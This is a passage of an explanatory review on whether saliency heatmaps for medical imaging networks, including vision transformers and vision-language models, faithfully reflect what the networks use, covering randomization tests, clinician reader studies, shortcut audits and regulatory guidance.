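The study used one network, which had an accuracy of only 57%. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this matters little, since a heatmap should be faithful to a bad network too, but the methods may well rank differently on a better one. The problem with the tests themselves is less likely to go away with a better network, because others have found it elsewhere. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and a method that comes first on one often comes last on another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong heatmap, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on the existing measures.

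*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compared seven measures of heatmap quality on brain MRI, using eight heatmap methods. Many of the measures had almost no correlation with clinical evidence, such as the volumes of brain regions and radiologists' judgement, and they often reflected the network's architecture more than the quality of the heatmap. The only measure that held up throughout was how stable a method's maps are when researchers retrain the network from different random starting weights. Eitel and Ritter measured the same repeatability on Alzheimer's scans in 2019. An edge detector would get a perfect score because it ignores the network, so researchers who adopt the measure would still need a randomization test to exclude such methods.

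## Transformers and image-and-text models, 2025–2026

Most randomization tests so far have used convolutional networks. Newer medical models are often vision transformers, and some add a language model so doctors can ask questions about a radiograph. Transformers have no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, so researchers build heatmaps from other parts of the network.

### From attention to a heatmap

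The list of numbers that a vision transformer keeps for each patch is a token, and in every layer each token takes in a weighted mix of all the tokens. The weights form a matrix

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold two learned transformations of the tokens, $d$ is the number of values each gives per token, and the softmax makes every row sum to 1. A layer computes several such matrices side by side, and each one belongs to an attention head. The simplest heatmap, last-layer attention, takes the class token's row in the last layer, averages it over the heads and lays the weights over the patches.

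By the last layer, a patch's token also contains information from other patches. Suppose an image has a left and a right patch. In the last layer, the class token takes 0.7 of its content from the left patch's token, 0.1 from the right one's and 0.2 from itself, so last-layer attention highlights the left patch. But in the layer before, the left token took 0.9 of its content from the right patch and only 0.1 from itself, while the right token kept its own content. A method called attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. It gives the left patch $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and the right patch $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.73$, so it highlights the right patch instead.

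Neither map changes with the diagnosis, so gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM weight the attention with the gradient of one diagnosis's score.

Grad-CAM can also work on the tokens directly. Let $z_{ik}$ be the $k$-th number in the token of patch $i$, and $N$ the number of patches. The method treats each $k$ as a feature map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{ik}}, \qquad E_i = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k z_{ik},\; 0\Big)$$

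Software then arranges the values $E_i$ in patch order, which gives a 14-by-14 grid for a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches.

The formula does not specify where in the network to take the tokens. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six possible places in every layer, along with different ways to compute the weights, and count well over 100 plausible maps for one standard transformer. On a photograph of a dog, some maps highlighted the dog and others its surroundings.

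They also read 175 computer-vision papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. For the method, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or work on another method designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified the transformer version or cited work that had introduced one. Readers of the other papers often can't tell which of the many possible maps the figures show, and researchers are free to pick the one that looks best.

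### Why convolutional results need not carry over

For many convolutional classifiers, the Grad-CAM values, before the method sets negative ones to zero, add up to the score minus a constant. This holds because the head averages the feature maps. A standard transformer instead computes the score from the class token, so the patches affect it only through attention.

Grad-CAM can produce a blank map if it uses the patch tokens from after the last layer's attention step. Those tokens no longer influence the class token, so their gradients and the weights $\alpha_k$ are zero. Wall and colleagues found nearly blank maps in the final layer. Using the tokens that enter the last layer avoids the problem.

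The position of a bright spot is also a less reliable guide to where the evidence was. In the two-patch example, the left token held mostly information from the right patch, so a bright spot on the left would have misled a reader. A transformer can likewise move information between patches showing a chest tube and patches showing a lung.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, show that a saliency map can move a long way with little change in the classifier's performance. They trained networks on 12,000 radiographs from the Hanoi collection, adding a penalty whenever the strongest part of a Grad-CAM map fell outside the radiologists' boxes. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 0.052 to 0.551, while the mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks patients for each finding, rose only from 0.506 to 0.575. The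 network may have learned to use signs of the disease, or merely to store its evidence in tokens inside the boxes. Faruqui and Dubey caution that the improvement is not direct evidence of causal faithfulness.

Attention can also mislead because a network may attend to something that hardly affects its answer. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a ViT-Base/16 network. On 123 of 200 chest radiographs (62%), one head attended mainly to the top left corner, where hospitals often print text. In one image, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of lettering. When the researchers filled the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention there fell in 158 of the 200 images.

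They then switched off this head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest radiographs. This changed 10 of the 200 predictions, and changes were no more common among the images with the corner problem (4.9%) than among the rest (5.2%). Switching off two more heads changed 10% of the predictions, again with no difference between the groups.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information from the text in many places, so removing a few heads doesn't help. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the text barely affects the diagnosis. They had found the head in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned what hospital labels mean. The head probably responds to small areas of high contrast and kept doing so after training on radiographs. Under either explanation, a heatmap of this head would show a bright corner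 on most images and reveal little about the diagnosis.

The breast MRI study gives a more favourable but modest result for attention maps. Besides the deletion test, Poolpol and colleagues ran an insertion test, which starts from an empty scan, restores the highest-ranked patches first and averages the network's confidence along the way. A higher average indicates a better map.

| Order of insertion | Average confidence |
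|---|---|
| Random | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.565 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.637 |

The confidence intervals for the two plain attention maps overlap with the one for random order. As in the deletion test, the bottom two methods lead partly because they have access to the diagnosis being scored. In an example with a malignant tumour, every method that makes a separate map for each diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely, so looking at the maps would not have shown which ones were faithful.

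### A map that ignores the last block

Poolpol and colleagues didn't randomize any weights. The clearest failure of a transformer map in a randomization test comes from veterinary medicine. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* describes six pretrained networks, three convolutional and three ViT-B/16, with a new output layer trained to classify photographs of cattle as healthy or as showing one of the two diseases.

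The researchers used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks. For the transformers, they used a gradient–activation map, which multiplies the tokens entering the last block by their gradients, and computed LeGrad maps for comparison. A block is one transformer layer, made up of attention and the steps that follow it.

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, designed that method specifically for transformers. It treats each layer $l$ as if the network ended there. It averages the layer's tokens, applies the output layer to get a provisional score $s^l$, and takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention matrix. It drops negative gradients, averages the rest into a map, and averages the maps over all $L$ layers:

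$$E = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} E^l, \qquad E^l = \operatorname{mean}\left[\max\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l},\,0\right)\right]$$

The inner mean averages over the heads and rows of the attention matrix, leaving one value per patch. On everyday photographs, LeGrad outlined objects with an intersection over union of 58.7%, compared with 47.5% for the next best method.

The cattle researchers first replaced the output layer's weights. The correlation between the new maps and the originals fell to between 0.025 and 0.191, compared with 0.950 to 0.983 between the two halves of the trained output layers. They then randomized only the last block, on 12 images.

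| Transformer | LeGrad, last block random | LeGrad, all blocks random | Images whose predicted class changed (last block random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs (AugReg) | 0.958 | 0.003 | 8 of 12 |
| Trained on images and captions (CLIP) | 0.938 | −0.060 | 4 of 12 |
| Trained to fill in hidden patches (MAE) | 0.957 | 0.122 | 6 of 12 |

The predicted class changed in a third to two thirds of the images, but the LeGrad maps stayed almost the same. The gradient–activation maps passed the randomization test, as did Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks. When the last block was randomized, their correlations with the original maps were between −0.070 and 0.105.

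The result follows from LeGrad's formula. Each layer's provisional score depends only on the blocks up to that layer and the output layer, so randomizing block 12 leaves 11 of the 12 maps in the average unchanged. If the 12 maps were equally strong and unrelated to each other, replacing one would leave a correlation of $11/12$, or 0.917. Maps from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which would raise the figure towards the 0.94 to 0.96 in the table.

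LeGrad's stability here is still a weakness, even though Binder and colleagues note that an accurate map may rightly stay similar when only the upper layers are random. The gradient–activation maps came from the same networks and did change, and the LeGrad average would change little under any fault confined to the last block. Plain attention has the same weakness at the output layer, which isn't used to compute it, so a cascade that begins there must leave last-layer attention and attention rollout unchanged at the first step.

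A coarser test can miss this. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that cascading randomization destroyed its maps on everyday photographs, but each step randomized several more blocks, and the maps were compared by eye.

The passes in the cattle study don't show that the maps mark disease. No veterinary specialist assessed the maps, and the researchers don't claim that they locate lesions. When the researchers shrank each photograph to 16 coloured blocks, far too coarse to show a blister, a simple classifier still recognised 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. Many of those photographs are close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands, so a classifier can infer the label from the layout alone. The six networks may have used the same cue.

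### Larger networks and pneumothorax

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether heatmaps improve with network size, as they might if larger networks learned features closer to a doctor's. They used five heatmap methods on 11 networks, from a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters to a ViT-L/16 with 303 million. The images were COVID-19 radiographs, pneumothorax radiographs and photographs of pets, all with outlines of the relevant area. In 90 statistical tests comparing sizes within each family of networks, the largest network was significantly best in only 11.

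At every size, the maps hardly located the pneumothorax, although the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus scored each radiograph's map by taking its top pixels, as many as the pneumothorax covered, and measuring the share that fell on the pneumothorax. The scores were between 0.009 and 0.033. A pneumothorax covered 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 0.014, and the best maps scored only about twice that.

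The randomization test used the pet photographs, not the radiographs. It gave random weights to ten randomly chosen layers of each network and scored the change in the saliency map as $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the old and new maps. A score of 1 means the two maps are uncorrelated.

| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
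| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.571 |

Taking the absolute value makes this test harder to pass than most, because a map with all its signs reversed counts as unchanged. Pretraining made a larger difference than model size, but the comparison between sizes is shaky because ten layers are more than half of a ResNet-18 and about a tenth of a ResNet-101.

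Cedro and Chlebus chose the pet images because the maps were most accurate on them, and reasoned that a method that failed there would probably fail elsewhere. But the maps did change when the weights were randomized, and passing the test on pet images doesn't imply that a method would pass on radiographs.

The Grad-CAM maps for the transformers need extra caution. They were computed from the tokens after the last block's attention step, where the patch gradients should be zero if the network predicts from the class token. On the pet images, the maps scored 0.313 and 0.315 for localization. The animals covered 29.7% of the image, so these scores were barely better than random.

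### Asking a model about a radiograph

An image-and-text model, usually called a vision-language model, takes a radiograph and a question such as "Is there an enlarged heart?" and generates a written answer. Its heatmap typically shows the attention weight from the last word of the question to each patch of the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked attention maps by covering each of 256 image patches in turn with grey and recording how far the model's preference for its answer dropped. They then correlated the resulting map of where the image mattered with the attention map. They did this for three versions of MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model (as released and after each of two kinds of light fine-tuning), and for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD.

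| Model | Correlation of attention with patch importance |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, as released | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD's positive figure is not a good sign, because the model gave the same answer with and without the image 99.1% of the time. Covering patches therefore changed almost nothing, and the importance map was nearly empty.

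The negative correlations are small, and MedGemma's were slightly positive on a second collection of radiographs, between 0.053 and 0.061. The attention maps are probably unrelated to what mattered, rather than inversely related to it. Sadanandan and Behzadan give these correlations only for image-and-text models, so there is no classifier to show what a good score would be. The grey fill may also have affected the results, although they report that no other fill produced a positive correlation.

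On 637 radiographs with radiologists' boxes, the released MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention in the correct box and between 4.2% and 5.2% in shifted or randomly placed boxes. The comparison with outlines from CheXlocalize is less clear-cut, because the fully fine-tuned MedGemma put 21.4% of its attention inside them, close to the 20.9% for the positive control, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121. The covering test is therefore better evidence against the attention maps than the comparison with outlines is.

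### Swapping the image instead of the weights

LLaVA-RAD shows that a heatmap can be irrelevant because the answer doesn't come from the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems for this problem with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Two were language models that received only the question, and one, built on the image network RAD-DINO, received only the radiograph.

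In one test, researchers kept the question but replaced the radiograph with another patient's, once from a patient with the same label for the relevant finding and once from a patient with the opposite label. They counted how many of a system's correct answers changed.

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | – |
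| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 0% | 0% | 55.3% |

LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question. The text-only MedGemma was more accurate than two systems that received the radiograph, and it scored 91.8% on a block of questions where the finding was always present. Even the systems that used the image left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the radiograph was replaced with one that made the opposite answer correct. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

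The image swap is a counterpart to the model randomization test. Randomizing the weights while keeping the image checks whether the heatmap depends on what the network learned, and swapping the image while keeping the weights checks whether the answer depends on the patient. In either test, an unchanged result rules out that dependence, but a change proves little. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the new image had the same label as when it had the opposite one, so the changes did not depend on the disease. Like the maps of other patients in the 2021 chest study, the same-label swap measures how much change to expect when nothing relevant has changed.

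Removing the image is a cruder test than swapping it for another radiograph, because the result depends on how a model behaves when it has no image. Without a radiograph, Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers. A swapped radiograph is still an ordinary input, so it also avoids the problem that artificial fills cause in deletion tests.

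Neither test can replace the other. Randomizing LLaVA-Med's weights would presumably change its attention, so its heatmaps could pass the 2018 test even if the radiograph had not affected the answer. Conversely, a model can use the image while its heatmap highlights the wrong region.

In 452 cases where the finding was present, Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that radiologists had marked. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, while blacking out a block of the same size elsewhere changed 9.6%. For RAD-DINO, which had responded most to the opposite-label swap, the figures were 6.3% and 2.8%. RAD-DINO evidently used the image, but its answers seldom depended on the marked region alone. A heatmap confined to that region would look right to a radiologist but would probably misrepresent what the network relied on.

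RAD-DINO, a radiology model, and MedGemma, a medical model, are foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data collections so that others can adapt them to many tasks. No one appears to have published a weight randomization test of heatmaps from a radiology foundation model. Chapagai and colleagues randomized an ordinary transformer classifier, and the pretrained networks in the cattle study had learned from everyday photographs.

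The attention maps in the MedGemma experiments would probably fail a randomization test. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged attention over layers 10 to 20 of a language model with 34 layers, numbered from 0. Attention in those layers doesn't depend on later layers, so randomizing the last 13 layers would turn the model's answers into nonsense but leave the heatmap identical.

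## What the results meant for heatmaps shown to clinicians, 2019–2026

Hospitals began using heatmaps before researchers had agreed on what the maps were useful for. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps located findings less well than radiologists did. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* noted that clinical practices were already using the maps as a quality check on software that reads chest X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research team, had published six heatmaps with his colleagues in 2017 to show what CheXNet had found. He now said that saliency maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Debate since then has been over whether to drop the maps, replace them or keep them for purposes other than judging individual patients.

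### The problem of the single patient

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues published an influential case against relying on explanations of this kind. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) disagree with much of it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They summarise its argument as being that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but can't assure a doctor about a particular patient, because the doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted models to be rigorously validated first.

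A plausible heatmap may add little. Suppose a network flags 100 radiographs for pneumonia and is right about 50 of them. Its heatmap highlights a cloudy patch of lung in 45 of the correct cases and 40 of the wrong ones. A doctor who accepts only the flags with such a heatmap accepts 85, of which 45, or 53%, are correct. That is only slightly better than the original 50%, and the 40 wrong diagnoses come with a picture that seems to support them. In the three-site study by Chapagai and colleagues, the heatmaps were mostly about as unhelpful for telling correct flags from wrong ones.

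The difficulty remains even if the map is accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a map that highlights the lower left part of a skin lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume the network used it. But the map shows only where the evidence was. If the same area contains a ruler or a surgical skin mark, which can accompany melanoma in the training photographs, the dermatologist can't tell which of them the network used. Babic and colleagues, whose 2021 critique HealthExec summarised in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that users believe they understand the model better, but they don't.

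Ghassemi also expected explanations to make people trust a model too much. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a seminar she gave in September 2020 about experiments on medical advice. Experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI, but they were as likely to follow it as non-experts, who trusted it more. She also cited a study in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula.

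Cinà and colleagues concede that much of the argument about single patients holds for images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, and a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't be sure that the network recognised a kidney. They think patient records are different. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. They also point out that doctors already weigh uncertain and conflicting test results, and could treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence.

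Cinà and colleagues propose training as the answer to misuse of heatmaps. They point out that many researchers misread p-values, and they don't consider this a good reason to give up significance testing. The comparison works only for heatmap methods that do what they are supposed to do. If a method's maps hardly depend on the network, training can't help a doctor find information that the maps don't contain.

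### Readers with and without heatmaps

A few studies have measured whether heatmaps help or mislead doctors in practice. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade diabetic eye disease on 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients. The ophthalmologists worked without help, with a neural network's grades, or with those grades and a heatmap made by integrated gradients.

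Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, reports that for moderate or worse disease, readers scored 79% without help, 88% with grades and 89% with grades and a heatmap. It calls these figures accuracy, but they are probably sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the readers caught), because it reports specificity separately. The grades therefore raised the score by nine points, and adding the heatmap raised it by one more.

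The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* says that readers in this study graded better with heatmaps than with predictions alone, while Arun and colleagues cite the study as evidence that saliency maps add nothing to a prediction. The one-point gap for moderate or worse disease is closer to the second reading. The review also mentions that accuracy fell for patients without the disease when readers had assistance, and that readers' confidence rose most when they had both grades and heatmaps. Ghassemi feared roughly this outcome, in which confidence rises with almost no gain in detection.

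Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with an AI prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

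Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations. With systematically biased predictions it was 11.3 points below baseline, and explanations did not make up for the harm. This counts against Young and colleagues' proposal to use heatmaps only as a warning. If the explanations in the trial did show the bias, the clinicians either missed it or didn't act on it. However, the trial used written cases in a survey, and clinicians might behave differently with real patients.

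### A heatmap before the diagnosis

The reader study most informative about heatmaps by themselves involved radiographers, the staff who take the images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers online. They deliberately used a network that had done well in the laboratory and badly on clinical images, a ResNet-152 trained on the MURA collection. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital.

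Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations. They judged every image unaided and then again with a heatmap. After the last image, they saw the network's prediction for the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answer.

| Share of correct answers | Unaided | With heatmap | After the network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
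| Network correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Network wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormal examinations | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Normal examinations | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| Students, all examinations | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers, all examinations | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |

Overall, the heatmap barely changed accuracy, while the network's verdict raised it by about eight points. When the network was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points in total, 3.5 of them after participants saw the heatmap but before they saw the verdict. Participants had been more accurate than usual on these examinations when working alone, so a useful heatmap would have left their answers unchanged.

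On abnormal examinations, the heatmap made accuracy significantly worse. With students and qualified staff weighted equally for this comparison, Rainey and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 65.9% unaided to 57.6% with the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the verdict. Most of the loss was among students, who fell from 63.3% to 50.7%. A heatmap without a verdict is hard to read, because software usually rescales the map so that something is bright even if the network found little. Students who had spotted a fracture may have changed their answers because the bright area was elsewhere. This is a guess, but students did report changing their minds after a heatmap more often than qualified staff did (23.5% of cases versus 14.3%).

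The participants' trust in AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. This was reasonable, since the network was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. The participants still lost accuracy on those nine, which fits Ghassemi's finding that people who rate advice as unreliable may follow it anyway.

The design has several weaknesses. Everyone saw the heatmap before the verdict, so the study can't show the effect of the verdict alone. A second look at an image might also change some answers, even without a heatmap. Unaided accuracy was close to chance. More than two fifths of the participants used a mobile phone, on which a hairline fracture is difficult to see.

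All three studies also omit a placebo-like comparison based on the randomization tests, in which some readers would see heatmaps from the trained network and others would see heatmaps from the same network with random weights. If both groups did equally well, any benefit would have come from having a picture to look at and not from what the network had learned. Prospective evaluations of whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment are scarce, according to a 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

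### Heatmaps that clinicians like

Clinicians' ratings are much easier to collect than trial results, but they can favour the wrong methods. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation for cross-sectional scans of the retina. Deep Taylor came first with a median rating of 3.85 out of 5, followed by guided backpropagation and SHAP.

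Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 tests. Deep Taylor normally passes back only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues proved that a layer-wise relevance propagation rule that does the same makes maps nearly independent of the class. So two of the methods clinicians preferred produce maps that depend little on the later layers, where a network combines simple patterns into a diagnosis.

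Eye specialists probably like guided backpropagation because it neatly traces the layers of the retina in a scan, and that tracing is also why it failed the randomization tests.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which match what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which reflect the computation that the network performed. A map that highlights a scanner artefact can be faithful but implausible if the network relied on the artefact. Durak and colleagues worry more about maps that are plausible but not faithful, because nobody can tell by looking that they are unfaithful.

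In 2026, *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* used plausibility to choose a heatmap method for a network that sorts retinal scans into six classes. One ophthalmologist and one AI specialist first assessed 100 heatmaps per method and kept three methods. Then 21 specialists rated these on a five-point scale for how well the highlighted region matched the network's diagnosis. A method called Token contRAST map scored highest, ahead of Grad-CAM++. The paper states that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility and not direct interpretability of the model.

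Choosing a method this way could hide a shortcut learned by the network. If the network had learned one, the faithful methods would have produced the odd-looking maps, and the two assessors would probably have discarded them in the first round. The network's 92% accuracy on patients from an outside clinic makes a crude shortcut less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Other recommended checks have the same gap. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, another 2026 review, warns that heatmaps can be persuasive without being faithful. It recommends validating them against experts' outlines of the lesion and testing whether they stay stable when the image changes slightly. A plain edge detector could do well on both checks because it follows the lesion's margin and hardly reacts to small changes, and only a test that alters the network would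 exclude it.

### Auditing the network instead of the patient

Even critics of heatmaps think they can help find faults in a network before hospitals rely on it. Ghassemi said in the 2020 seminar that explanations should help audit and monitor these systems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) is a well-known example of this use on chest radiographs.

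They trained DenseNet-121 networks to recognise COVID-19 in the same way as several recent studies. The 408 radiographs with COVID-19 came from figures in publications and other web sources, while those without it came from ChestX-ray14, which contains images from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. They did well on new images from the same mixture but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish collection also did badly on images from elsewhere, although all the images in that collection came from one region.

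To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

They then tested the suspicion by swapping the laterality markers between a radiograph with COVID-19 and one without. The type of marker more common in COVID-19 images raised the network's predicted odds of the disease, and the other type lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output significantly less. Moving the collarbone region of a radiograph to the top border, where it tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

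The heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence. A laterality marker is a bright letter with sharp edges, so guided backpropagation would probably highlight it whatever the network had learned. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's transformer had an attention head that highlighted corner text on most radiographs, but switching the head off rarely changed a diagnosis. The marker swap, which this audit used to test the hypothesis suggested by the heatmaps, is stronger evidence because its result doesn't depend on any heatmap method.

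An audit averages over many patients, which removes the random errors of single maps but not an error that the method makes every time. Suppose a network ignores the markers, but the saliency method highlights them on 600 of 1,000 radiographs because they are bright. An auditor could mistake this for proof that the network uses the markers as a shortcut. If the auditor randomizes the network's weights, the method will still highlight the markers on about 600 radiographs, which shows that the first count was not evidence of a shortcut. Randomization tests may therefore be more useful to someone who audits a network than to a doctor with one patient.

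Heatmaps also miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, even on images from other hospitals. Either could serve as a clue to COVID-19, and neither has a clear location in the image. To find a wider range of features, they trained image-generating networks to make COVID-19-negative radiographs look positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

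This work bears on the claim that validation should come first. A network that uses a shortcut available in every hospital, such as the patient's sex, can pass a test at a new hospital and still be unsound. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation isn't enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their experiments support the first conclusion well but give less support to heatmaps, because the firm results came from the marker swaps and the networks trained to recognise sex and beam direction.

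Cinà and colleagues add that developers who find in an audit that a model relies on something clinically absurd can discard it before anyone pays for a randomized trial. This seems right, provided that the developers first confirm the finding, since a bad map could lead them to discard a good model.

### Replacing the heatmap

Arun and colleagues' advice to train detection or segmentation networks serves clinicians who want to know where a disease is. For clinicians who want reasons, they mention networks that output familiar features, such as shape and texture, as an intermediate step, so a doctor could check those features against the image. They concede that this approach depends on the quality of the features.

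They also cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that medicine should use models people can understand from the start, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Durak and colleagues agree, provided such a model performs comparably. Cinà and colleagues describe a stroke prediction model that is as readable as an ordinary clinical score and as accurate as the best alternatives. But Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer applies especially to well-structured data, which radiographs are not, so the stroke example doesn't settle whether an understandable model can be as accurate on radiographs.

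Ghassemi said in her seminar that doctors mostly need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and an estimate of uncertainty addresses this more directly than a heatmap. Durak and colleagues describe two common ways to estimate uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. A deep ensemble compares the answers of several separately trained networks. A hospital could send the images with the most variable answers to a radiologist first. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, even the network's plain confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the heatmaps did, though only modestly. Uncertainty estimates can also fail, since a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar kind of image.

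### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Official guidance still favours explanations. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, makes explainability one of its six principles. CLAIM, a checklist for papers about AI in medical imaging, asks researchers who use methods such as saliency maps to describe how they validated those methods. It leaves the choice of validation to the researchers, so either a randomization test or a comparison with boxes drawn by radiologists would satisfy it.

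Researchers have rarely validated their explanations. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of 490 studies that used deep learning, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one used a formal measure of its quality. Much of that period came before CLAIM, which dates from 2020. Some recent papers word their claims more carefully. *Deep learning-based multiclass classification for the diagnosis of hand arthritis*, a 2026 study of hand radiographs, presents its heatmaps as qualitative support for the network's plausibility, not as proof of its reasoning.

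In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device, even if the software explains its output. The FDA treats marking images as part of the software's purpose. Its triage category covers software that alerts clinicians to urgent images without marking any place on them, while software that points out suspicious areas belongs to separate categories for detection and diagnosis.

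The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published non-binding joint principles on transparency in June 2024. The principles encourage makers to tell users about a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data and, where appropriate, its model or algorithmic approach.

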